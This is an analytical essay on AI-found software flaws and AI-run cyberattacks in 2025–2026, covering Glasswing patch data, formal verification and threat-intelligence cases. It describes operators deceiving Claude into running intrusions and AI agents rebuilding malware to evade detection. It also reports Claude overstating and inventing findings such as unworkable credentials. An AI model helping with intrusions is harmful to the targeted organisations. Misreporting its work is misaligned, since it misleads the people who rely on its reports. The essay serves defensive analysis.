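Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were among the first partners in Project Glasswing, and over 40 other organisations received access. On its launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promises up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare.

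Partners search their own software and tell Anthropic what they find. Anthropic separately searches open-source projects with Mythos Preview and other Claude models and publishes the totals on a dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) copied the 22 May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for 2 November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
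|---|---|---|
| Candidates, before any human check | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled, but the number still open tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent roughly 21 reports a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the reports they already had. The real backlog is somewhat smaller, because some reports are wrong and Anthropic does not hear about every repair. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

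Most of the candidates have not reached a maintainer. By November the security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 as real, or 94%. Yet Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports that went through the firms. Some of the confirmed flaws were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic also says that many real ones are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. It sent another 3,225 to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases at their request, so those maintainers have to check the reports themselves.

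The model also rated severity less reliably than its 89% agreement with contractors in April suggested. By late May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 candidate flaws that the model rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 were real but rated only 1,094 of those (69%) high or critical. Assuming the remaining candidates are confirmed at the same rates, Anthropic expects nearly 3,900 serious flaws in the open-source code it had scanned by May.

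#### Ten thousand flaws and a few hundred entries

In the May update, Anthropic also said that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Few of these are public. The security company VulnCheck tracks entries credited to Anthropic in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of known vulnerabilities. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's entries.

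Both numbers can be right. The ten thousand flaws were mainly in the partners' own software. Cloudflare, for example, found 2,000 bugs in its systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. When a company repairs a service that only it runs, its customers don't need to install anything, so it has little reason to publish an entry. Developers who catch a flaw before release have even less reason to publish one. When other people run the software, the entry may not appear until the disclosure period ends, and open-source maintainers sometimes ship a fix without any notice. VulnCheck's count would also tend to miss flaws that a partner found with Mythos and reported under its own name.

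This explains why the two numbers don't conflict, but it doesn't confirm the larger one, which depends on what partners told Anthropic. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but thought there was "something fishy about the data", since almost nothing had been patched. He objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing the details.

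VulnCheck goes further and calls the results "a staggering failure". It counts only 217 repairs, 15 of them since early September, a period in which Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates. The 217 are entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which covers 7,349 findings and reveals each one in stages. This probably explains much of the gap between VulnCheck's count and Anthropic's own total of 629. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presents 217 as the whole project's result, but the ledger leaves out all fixes partners made to their own code.

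VulnCheck also wrongly takes the 1,670 entries marked as duplicates as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck's point about the 94% confirmation rate is stronger. That rate includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so fewer than 94% of the findings call for a new repair.

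#### Repairs by the owners of the code

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That is nearly three times as many as maintainers had patched by late May across all the open-source projects on Anthropic's dashboard. Anthropic reports that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It says the businesses were faster because they were repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers who receive reports from strangers.

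The figures come from Anthropic, which sells the tool and does not give the severity of the 2,100. But the explanation is plausible, and it implies a shortage of people with the time and authority to change the code. Anthropic's spending did not match that shortage well. The company offered up to 25 times as much in model credits as it donated to open-source security organisations. Credits can pay for AI-written patches, and many partners use Mythos to write them, but a volunteer still has to decide whether to accept each one.

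### What an incomplete repair is worth

Suppose that an attacker can reach 100 flaws in a system and the defenders fix 95 of them. The attacker finds each of the remaining five with a probability of 20%, independently of the others. The chance that he finds at least one is

1 − 0.8^5 = 67%

The attacker was practically certain to find a flaw before the repairs, and fixing 95 of the 100 flaws has lowered his chance by only a third. If the defenders fix four more, leaving one, his chance falls to 20%. Those four repairs reduce the risk more than the first 95, though anyone counting patches would have thought the work almost finished before the last four began.

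Partial repair is worth more when an attacker needs more than one flaw to get through. With five flaws remaining, his chance is about 26% if he needs two, compared with 67% if he needs only one. A sandbox gives defenders this advantage because it forces an attacker to break out of one program before he can reach another.

A head start can also prompt earlier attacks. JD Work, whom Mowshowitz cites, expected groups already hoarding secret exploits to use them quickly after the April announcement, before repairs made them worthless.

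### Whether the flaws run out

The value of a head start depends on how many flaws are left once defenders have used it. Mowshowitz describes three possibilities. In the first, a good enough analysis might make a program permanently secure. In the second, which he presumes is the case, each stronger model might find flaws that earlier ones missed, so software repaired with Mythos would be easy to attack with its successor. In the third and worst, a head start isn't enough, and attackers win unless defenders keep a large edge in resources indefinitely, because an attacker can concentrate on one point while defenders have to cover them all.

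In the worst case, if ten attackers search separately for the one flaw left in the example, the chance that at least one finds it is 89%, up from 20% with a single attacker.

Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by running new models on code already fixed with older ones. If the software can be made secure for good, each new model should find fewer and less serious flaws. If further layers of flaws remain, a new model should find another large batch, including types the old one never reported. To test for the worst case, researchers would run the same model again on a single component with a much larger budget. If it kept finding serious flaws, the side that spent more would win even when both had the same model. The code would have to stay unchanged throughout, since new features bring new flaws.

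Mozilla's work on Firefox is close to the first of these experiments. Mozilla used Opus 4.6 on version 148 and repaired the vulnerabilities it found. Two versions later, Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find 271, over ten times as many. This is only moderate evidence for the idea of further layers, because Anthropic does not report how much of Firefox each model searched or how long it took. Opus 4.6 might have found many of the 271 with more effort.

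Buterin (2026), in *Vitalik*, quotes Mozilla's more hopeful argument that the number of defects is finite and that defenders will at last be able to find them all. Mythos found only one minor vulnerability in curl, as one would expect if few were left, but AISLE's system then found six more.

Repeated discoveries can help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one search finds 100 flaws and a second, independent search finds 80, including 40 that the first also found. The second search found 40% of the first search's flaws. If it also found 40% of all flaws, there were about 200 in total, and since the two searches together found 140, about 60 are left. But this estimate is too low if there are flaws that neither search could find, as Mowshowitz suspects. Duplicates on Anthropic's ledger jumped from two in September to 1,670 in November because Anthropic went back and marked repeats it had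 previously counted as separate findings, so the jump is not a sign that flaws are running out.

Even if Mozilla is right that defects are finite, programmers keep adding more. If, for example, each version of a program introduces 20 new flaws, and developers find and fix half of all the flaws present before release, the number left in each release settles at 20. At that point, each version has 20 old flaws and 20 new ones, and half of the 40 are fixed. With a model that finds 90%, the number settles at about two. Better tools could therefore make software much safer without making it free of flaws.

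### Buterin's case for machine-checked proofs

Buterin hopes to do better than this for the most important software. He makes his case in an essay that Kumar, in *AI + Formal Verification*, identifies as "A shallow dive into formal verification", published on 18 May 2026. Like Mozilla, he expects a difficult transition and then a world that favours defenders more than it did before. He rejects the view that a defender must always outspend the attacker.

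Formal verification means writing a proof in a form that a computer can check. Buterin begins with the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Every third number is even. Testing the first thousand numbers would not rule out a later exception, but a proof does. The sequence starts with two odd numbers, so the third is even. The next two sums each add an odd and an even number, so both are odd, and the pattern repeats forever. In a proof language such as Lean, a program checks that every step follows from the previous ones.

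A computer program is a mathematical object, so people can prove statements about what it does. A proof that FreeBSD's file server never copies more data than fits in the space set aside for it would have ruled out the 17-year-old flaw, whatever packet an attacker sent. Buterin's own example is the messaging app Signal. Researchers are proving that anyone who could break its key exchange just by listening in could also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be too hard. If similar proofs cover the code that people actually run, users can read the short proven statement instead of examining the whole program.

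Such proofs have existed for almost 60 years, but they are so tedious to write that few programmers bother. Buterin thinks AI changes this. A model can write both the program and the proof, and can work for hours without supervision because the checker rejects any invalid step. It can also write fast code that people can hardly read, then prove that the code behaves exactly like a slower, readable version. A person only has to check that the model proved the right statement. This check is necessary because a model Buterin was using once replaced the statement with an easier one.

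He doesn't expect people to verify everything. He thinks AI will produce a lot of hasty code and the number of bugs will rise. He therefore expects software to divide into a small secure core and less secure parts around it, which run in sandboxes with only the permissions they need. If an outer part fails, the core still protects the user's money and data. He wants developers to keep the core small, or shrink it, and to use the gains from AI to make it safer. He thinks the core could include at least part of an operating system's kernel, Ethereum, and perhaps hardware.

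With this design, Mowshowitz's question could have different answers for different parts of a system. The core might be permanently secure while each new model kept finding flaws in the software around it.

#### What a proof leaves out

Buterin gives much of the case against his own proposal. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and people can forget to specify something important. He describes an encryption scheme from 1979 with a correct proof that anyone who could decrypt messages could also factor a very large number. The proof did not cover an attacker who tricked the owner into decrypting messages of the attacker's choice. Such an attacker could use the results to factor the number and break the scheme completely.

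Other failures occurred where verified code relied on unverified code. Researchers found in 2011 that CompCert, a verified compiler, could produce an instruction containing a number too large for the processor's format, because its designers had assumed another tool would catch the error. In November 2025 a cryptographic library from Cryspen, which specialises in verified software, turned out to generate different keys and signatures from the same input on different machines. The faulty part had no completed proof. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, published by Cryspen, Bhargavan (2026) says it is important to be precise about what such proofs guarantee and to resist simplifying for a larger audience.

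Hardware is a further problem, because someone who measures tiny changes in a chip's power use can sometimes recover a secret key even when the program is perfect. Researchers try to prove security against this too, but they need a mathematical model of what the attacker can measure, and real chips can leak in ways the model omits. Buterin concludes that no proof can establish security in the ordinary sense, which depends on what people want and expect. He sees a proof as one more statement of what a program should do, which a computer can compare with the other statements to find contradictions.

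Mowshowitz had already raised two of these objections in April. He thinks that the physical world is too strange for proofs to provide security in practice, and that the most important software is too complex to verify in full. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes the technique and wants it as part of a varied portfolio, but says that many papers "substantially over-claim".

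Buterin in effect answers the complexity objection with the small core, so his reply depends heavily on how small that core can be. Proving all 35,000 or so files of FreeBSD's kernel correct would be an enormous project, and shrinking the kernel would mean rewriting an operating system that people already use.

Cryptocurrency software is a better place to start, because it is smaller and a single mistake can be ruinous. Bankless, a crypto newsletter, reports that Zcash's developers fixed a critical bug that could have let someone create fake coins, but could not prove that nobody had already done so. Proving in advance that such code is correct would be very valuable. Buterin's best examples come from this field, so they are weaker evidence about software in hospitals and power stations.

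Buterin and Mowshowitz also disagree about open-source code. Mowshowitz thinks open-source projects worth attacking may have to hide their code. Buterin considers that a bleak future, since people would have to trust a few powerful organisations. If proofs work as he hopes, attackers would gain little from seeing the published code of a verified core.

### Systems that get patches late or never

Even Kapoor and Narayanan, who are generally optimistic about defence, accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. A hospital with few technical staff may leave a patch uninstalled for months. Some of the equipment that worries Schneier and Raghavan, such as electrical transformers, may never get a patch, however good its owner's staff are.

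Patches protect people who install them but also reveal the flaws to attackers, so a repair programme can harm people who can't update their systems. If software companies release patches faster, the gap in safety between the two groups widens unless installation also speeds up.

In June, Anthropic added power, water and healthcare organisations to Project Glasswing, which then had about 200 members. But it estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Many of the new members are vendors whose code other organisations rely on. Including vendors is an efficient way to find and fix flaws, though their customers still have to install the fixes.

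For everyone else, Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on any particular patch, such as safer default settings, two-factor authentication and thorough logs. Security engineers have given this advice for years, and an organisation doesn't need a frontier model to follow it. It is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience.

### Whether slow patching counted against the optimists

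Yudkowsky argued in 2025 that society doesn't build defensive AI before the harm arrives. Project Glasswing, a large repair effort, began in April 2026, before any known catastrophe from AI hacking, which counts against a strict version of his claim. A weaker version, that society starts early but does too little, fits the dashboard data well.

The slow repairs are awkward for d/acc because some of the world's richest companies were trying to speed up defence with the best model available. Finding flaws became much faster, but repairs did not keep up where volunteers had to make them. Still, Buterin's prediction of July 2025 was mainly about developers who check new code before release, and Firefox is an encouraging example of what a well-staffed developer can do. His prediction also applied only if strong bug finders were openly available, and Mythos Preview was not.

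Seven months of slow patching should lower confidence in a quick transition, but it is only weak evidence against his claim about the endgame, because he never said how long the transition would take. His May essay called the challenge severe, but it appeared four days before Anthropic published the first dashboard figures, so it can't be a response to them.

Slow patching is close to what normal-technology advocates would expect, and volunteers who ask Anthropic to slow down illustrate how slowly organisations adapt. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect attackers to be as slow. Together, these claims imply that attackers will use new tools before hospitals install the repairs. That is a problem for writers who expect automated bug-finding to help mainly defenders, as fuzzers did.

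Slow patching isn't yet a refutation, since it causes harm only if attackers exploit the unrepaired flaws. By November VulnCheck had seen attackers use just two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. This is mildly reassuring, but the count excludes the thousands of flaws that no catalogue lists. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, thinks defenders could and would patch much faster in an emergency, although many systems would still go unrepaired. If he is right, organisations patched slowly in 2026 partly because most felt little pressure, and a serious wave of attacks would better show how fast they can patch.

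## Intrusions run with AI, and what threat-intelligence reports show

Most public evidence about how attackers use AI comes from threat-intelligence reports, in which a company or government agency describes attackers it has observed. In January 2025 Google's investigators thought AI was saving hackers time without giving them new abilities. In November 2026 the company said that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

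Some attackers did change their methods in those 22 months, but Google also shifted from summarising how hackers in general used AI in 2025 to highlighting a few unusual systems in 2026. Hackers in general changed less, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published that May, still lists research and troubleshooting as attackers' most common uses of AI.

### Helper, component or operator

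When AI is a helper, a person carries out the attack and uses the AI to look up facts about a target, translate a message or correct code. Google's January 2025 study of how attackers used its Gemini chatbot found little beyond this kind of help. State-sponsored groups from more than 20 countries had tried Gemini, but they had not found new techniques or vulnerabilities with it, according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*. Google's investigators wrote that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". International Business Times UK's headline, *Google Gemini AI Successfully Defends Against Hackers*, claimed more than Google had shown.

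Attackers can also build AI into malware, which then contacts a language model while running and acts on the answer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes five malware families with AI features. Attackers had used three of them in real operations, and the other two were experimental. APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used one of the three against Ukraine, which was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

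Malware of this kind is harder to recognise but not much more independent. APT28 had written its requests to the model in advance, so people had already decided what to steal. The malware also needs a working connection to a model that somebody else may control, and Google shut down the resources behind an experimental malware family that relied on Gemini. In *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*, Joyce, the vice-president in charge of Google's threat intelligence, described attackers as experimenting.

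When AI runs an intrusion, it carries out most of the steps itself. It examines a network, tries something, reads the result and chooses what to try next. People often call this "autonomous". The number of decisions a person makes in each intrusion, and the minutes those decisions take, are a better measure of autonomy than the share of the work that software does, because a conventional scanner can test a million addresses without help and nobody considers it a hacker. An operation that needs a person's approval has to wait while that person sleeps, and the person's time limits how many attacks they can run at once.

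### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known case of AI carrying out intrusions itself is a 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts and warning targets as it went. It confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but gave no exact number.

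Anthropic says the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. A person chose each target, and the model mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and prepared an attack. A person had to approve the launch of the attack, the use of stolen credentials on other machines, and the choice of data to take. After some intrusions, the group seems to have handed its access to other teams.

For two stretches of work, Anthropic also gives times. In one, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In the other, the model spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. At the midpoints of these ranges, the minutes of AI work for each minute of human work come to

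(150 + 240) ÷ (6 + 12.5) ≈ 21

An operator who only reviewed could therefore keep about 20 intrusions going at once. On these figures, people contributed less than 5% of the working time. Anthropic puts their share of the "total effort" at 10–20% but does not explain how it measured effort.

The model's mistakes reduce this advantage. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check whatever it told them. If checking took an extra hour per intrusion, the ratio would fall from 21 to about 5:

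390 ÷ (18.5 + 60) ≈ 5

Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But in the same document it describes the campaign as a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", which is hard to reconcile with a person approving every escalation.

Anthropic also argues that the pace of the activity, which reached several operations per second, proves that the model was working autonomously. The pace proves only that nobody was typing each request, since ordinary scanning software is just as fast and makes no decisions. Records of the model choosing its next step based on what it had just found would be better evidence, but Anthropic describes such choices without publishing the records.

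### The critics and their answers

Security researchers complained mainly that nobody could check Anthropic's account. Investigators usually publish the traces that intruders leave, such as the addresses of the computers they used, so that other organisations can search their own systems for them. Anthropic published none of these traces, which are called indicators of compromise. In the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, the computer scientist Toby Murray points out that defenders therefore could not tell whether the same group had attacked them. By contrast, he notes, the US government's cybersecurity agency had recently published detailed indicators for another Chinese espionage campaign.

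Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made the same complaint and added that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things", as CyberScoop reported. Daniel Card, another researcher, dismissed the announcement as a marketing stunt, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. He asked in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* why the models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time.

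Tentler seems to have misread the figure. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, not that it succeeded or complied 90% of the time, and said plainly that much of what Claude reported was wrong. Anthropic also said that the operators deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, which would explain why it helped them.

Beaumont was right about the tools, and Anthropic agrees. It says the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs that security testers use every day, and that the group's own contribution was to connect them to the model. Anthropic's investigators returned to this point in June 2026 in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). They counted 30 techniques in the GTG-1002 campaign, fewer than some accounts they rated low-risk had used. The group used ordinary tools, which helps defenders because they already know how to detect them.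 That doesn't contradict Anthropic's main claim that a few people did work that used to need a large team.

The suspicion of marketing is harder to settle. Anthropic used the occasion to argue that defenders need Claude, which is also a sales argument. But it also disclosed that Claude had made up results for a paying customer, which an advertisement would be unlikely to include.

Anthropic had no good answer for why the indicators were missing. It shared information with the authorities and affected organisations, but that didn't help anyone else check its account. Its next major report, in September 2026, included indicators for several cases. It is reasonable to believe that a state-sponsored group used Claude to break into several organisations, because Anthropic could see its own customers' activity. The 80–90% figure deserves less confidence, because Anthropic estimated it using an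 unpublished method and records only it holds.

### From extortion to automated exploits

Anthropic had reported AI taking part in live attacks before GTG-1002. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic later said that people had directed the earlier hacking operations much more closely than in GTG-1002.

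Google's account of the same period was less alarming. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in February 2026, still described "productivity gains" for attackers in the last quarter of 2025, in researching targets, writing deceptive messages and developing malware.

#### A zero-day with a machine's handwriting

That changed in May, when Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. Criminal groups had planned to use it on many victims at once. It bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, although the attacker still needed a valid password. Google reported the flaw to the tool's makers, who fixed it, and thinks this may have prevented the attack. The criminals' own mistakes probably also hindered them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day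 exploit* (2026).

Google did not think the criminals had used Gemini, so it had no record of their requests to a model. It inferred AI's involvement from the script, which had textbook formatting, long explanations and a severity score that the model had apparently invented. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the script. Google's investigators have high confidence that AI helped with both. They point out that the flaw was an error in the program's logic, which fuzzers tend to miss and language models can increasingly detect.

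Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison with fuzzers works less well for flaws of this kind. Developers who have run fuzzers for years may have removed most of the errors that crash a program, but few of those that let an unauthorized user in while the program runs normally.

#### Counting accounts

Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, which gives a better idea of what is typical than individual cases can. Of these accounts, 69% had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, had used it to move from machine to machine inside a network. Most attackers were therefore using AI to prepare, and either did the rest themselves or never got that far.

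Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The score adds up points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. An attacker who builds working malware but never uses it can still score highly, so the rise doesn't mean successful attacks increased by the same proportion. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the rise. They also included only accounts with enough information to classify the techniques, and more active accounts usually provide more of it.

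GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100. Guru and colleagues attribute this to how the group had connected the model to its tools, which let the model move from one stage to the next without human intervention. They expect such setups to distinguish dangerous attackers in future, as more people learn to use AI for the individual steps.

#### The cases of autumn 2026

Google reported on 8 September that attackers were moving from simple requests to more autonomous uses of AI in live operations, leaving defenders less time to respond (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month, reports that the way the Chinese group GTG-1002 worked has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. Anyone can now download software that does much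 of what GTG-1002 had to build.

One case involved a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents altered and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Security companies have long relied on each detection causing attackers weeks of new work. Anthropic thinks attackers can now, "at least in theory", recover faster than defenders can respond.

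In another case, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, had Claude search for flaws around the clock. A single search of network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. The group also found previously unknown flaws in a major product that companies install to detect intruders, and confirmed them in its own laboratory.

People still chose the targets in these cases and reviewed what the AI had taken. Anthropic says it picked the cases because they were notable, not typical. The hackers had used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so they evidently didn't need Mythos to run a campaign. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos or the related Fable models, which carry extra safeguards.

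Press accounts made the cases sound somewhat larger than Anthropic's report did. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says that the Russian campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations. Anthropic's count includes organisations that the group had only planned to attack or had examined from outside, and Anthropic says the group stole email records from at least eight. Microsoft's own account of the group's thefts from hotel guests, published in July, supports part of the story. But according to Anthropic, that account was about the method of theft, so it does little to confirm how much of the work AI did.

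In November Google announced an AI cyberattack that *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) calls a first of its kind. Investigators had found a system named exploit_agent on a server that its owner had left exposed to the internet. The system worked out what newly released patches repaired and attacked machines that had not yet installed them. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* reports that it could do all this without human intervention.

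exploit_agent needs no human decisions between the release of a patch and the attack, though the person who built it apparently preferred French media, entertainment and education websites as targets. It is less clear how much happened automatically after a break-in. The server held victims' data and tools for exploring their networks, but Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had entered. Otto adds that such tools are fast but leave plenty of traces, which gives defenders a chance to notice them.

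| Case | Source | What people did | What AI did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Anthropic | Chose targets, approved each escalation | 80–90% of the tactical work | A handful of intrusions among about 30 targets |
| Criminals' zero-day, May 2026 | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Planned a mass attack | Helped find and exploit the flaw | Google may have prevented its use |
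| Russian espionage, 2026 | Anthropic | Refined the instructions | Ran deceptive email campaigns, rebuilt detected malware | Email records from at least eight organisations |
| Breach by affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group, 2026 | Anthropic | Directed the theft | "Nearly all of the work" | Access tokens for over 40 organisations in about 34 hours |
| Chinese-speaking operators, 2026 | Anthropic | Built the system, carried out some intrusions | Searched for flaws continuously | More than a dozen possible zero-days in a month |
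| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Business Standard | Built the system | Studied patches and attacked unpatched machines | Stolen data, unknown number of victims |

### What the companies cannot see

An AI company can monitor only the people who use its own models. Anthropic says it can see only Claude usage, though it thinks attackers probably use other leading models in much the same way. A capable group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't appear in any AI company's records.

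This selection effect can create a false trend. Suppose 100 groups use AI for hacking. Eighty are unskilled and use a company's hosted model, and the company catches half of them. The other 20 are skilled and run private models. The company sees 40 groups, all unskilled, and reports that AI mostly attracts amateurs. The next year, all 100 groups are as skilled as before, but half of the skilled ones switch to the hosted model. The company still catches half of the groups using its model, so it now sees 40 unskilled groups and five skilled ones, and reports that AI hackers are becoming more sophisticated.

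Early reports of "nothing new" could therefore have missed serious attackers, and later reports of growing danger could partly reflect a change in who was using the companies' products. Companies also choose which cases to publish. A report on the most striking cases of the past eight months will be alarming even if the typical attacker still uses AI for help with code.

Google can see more than its own users' requests because it also investigates break-ins at other companies. This allowed it to report an exploit that it thinks somebody else's model had helped to write. But an investigator working from the victim's side can't see the instructions given to the model, and has to infer AI's role from clues such as the style of the code. Criminals can remove some of this evidence by deleting the model's chatty explanations. Detection can also depend on luck. Google learned of exploit_agent, which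 ran partly on models hosted by its operator, from a server that had carelessly been left unsecured.

None of these reports can therefore give the share of all intrusions in which AI did most of the work. To estimate that share, investigators would have to sample break-ins regardless of whether AI was involved, then match them with records from the companies that host models. Guru and colleagues took a small step in this direction by contributing some of their results to Verizon's annual study of data breaches, but their accounts still came only from Claude.

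### Whether the reports should change anyone's mind

Google reported in January 2025 that AI was saving professional hackers some time but not giving them new abilities. Pessimists still forecast rapid progress. *AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo and colleagues about two months later, predicted a good AI hacker by the end of the year. Google's findings were consistent with that forecast. Dean put AI's hacking horizon in December 2024 at only ten minutes, and a model with such a short horizon would save professionals time without giving them new abilities. The report fitted the normal-technology view equally well, so it gave readers little reason to prefer either view.

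GTG-1002 was not much better as a test. It matched the scenario's timing for a capable AI hacker, but Narayanan and Kapoor also expect attackers to adopt AI faster than ordinary organisations do. The invented credentials also fit their argument that a model's abilities are a poor guide to how well it works in practice. The hours that Claude worked between approvals can't be used to check Dean's forecast of a 50-minute horizon for December 2025, because Dean measures the time a team of professionals would need and Anthropic reports how long the model took.

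Anthropic gave one figure closer to Dean's forecast of a fivefold increase during 2025. In a shorter account of the campaign, it said its tests showed cyber capabilities doubling in six months, a rate that would mean a fourfold increase in a year. The two measures may differ, but the similar rates support his reading of the trend up to that point.

The later cases challenge the optimists more. Buterin expects defenders to win once strong bug finders are openly available, but the Chinese-speaking operators found unknown flaws in a security product, and they used models that any software company could buy. He could answer that the product's makers had not yet had time to use the same tools, which is plausible in 2026 but will become less so each year. His essay on formal verification appeared a week after Google's report on the criminals' zero-day, and neither that exploit nor GTG-1002 had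 changed his long-run conclusion.

Matthews quotes John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat-intelligence group, as saying that attackers are mostly still going after "known, unfixed issues", only much faster and at greater scale. This could give some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay recommends the ordinary maintenance that would stop such attacks. But exploit_agent starts when a patch comes out, so resilience has to include much faster updates, or other protection for machines that can't be updated that quickly.

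The evidence gives mixed support to the pessimists' case for restricting powerful models. Anthropic could detect and ban the attackers described in its reports because they were using its service, so control over access did some good. But the operator of exploit_agent ran it partly on models he hosted himself, and no company could ban him from those. If those models did an important part of the work, the delay before attackers can run such tools privately is closer to the months that Kapoor and Narayanan estimate than to the five years in Buterin's rule of thumb.

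## How much damage followed as the capability spread

The harm from AI hacking depends partly on how good open-weight models are, since no company can cut off their users. These models improved quickly in 2026, and by September the best of them could build a complete exploit without help, according to Anthropic. Yet no AI-assisted attack known by early December had done damage on the scale that some pessimists feared.

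### From an exploit to a loss

An exploit does no harm until someone uses it. That person needs access to a capable model, a reason to attack, enough skill to run the rest of the intrusion, and a target whose defences fail. A criminal also needs a way to make money from the break-in. A better model helps a lot with some of these and hardly at all with others.

Being able to hack with AI does little to give someone a motive to do it. Mowshowitz wrote in April that the world had been lucky so far, because most people are good, competence and goodness tend to go together, and "people don't do things", especially new things. He expects this luck to run out but doesn't know when. Greenblatt, the safety researcher, thinks skilled attackers mostly wouldn't cause huge financial damage even if they could, though they might still badly weaken American national security. A spy who quietly copies secrets,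 for example, may do great harm that isn't counted in financial losses.

Finding a way in is only part of a criminal's work. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, and that the larger change would come from private AI agents that help with many tasks at once. Suppose a ransomware gang spends 100 hours on each victim, 10 of them on getting in. A model that cuts those 10 hours to 1 brings the total to 91, so the gang can attack about 10% more victims. An agent that halves the time for every task brings the total to 50, so the gang can attack twice as many.

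GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* identifies a shortage of "elite exploits" as the main obstacle to worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Elite exploits work on widely used software, give the attacker extensive control and need no action by the user. Mythos Preview's strength was in building exploits, so a model like it could matter much more for worms than for ransomware.

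Defences are the hardest part to judge from laboratory tests. On 1 December AISI, the British government institute that had tested Mythos Preview, published results from a more difficult simulated network called Zero Energy. Its builders had hardened the network and had not deliberately included a route for the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control in every completed run. The median run with the newer model took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

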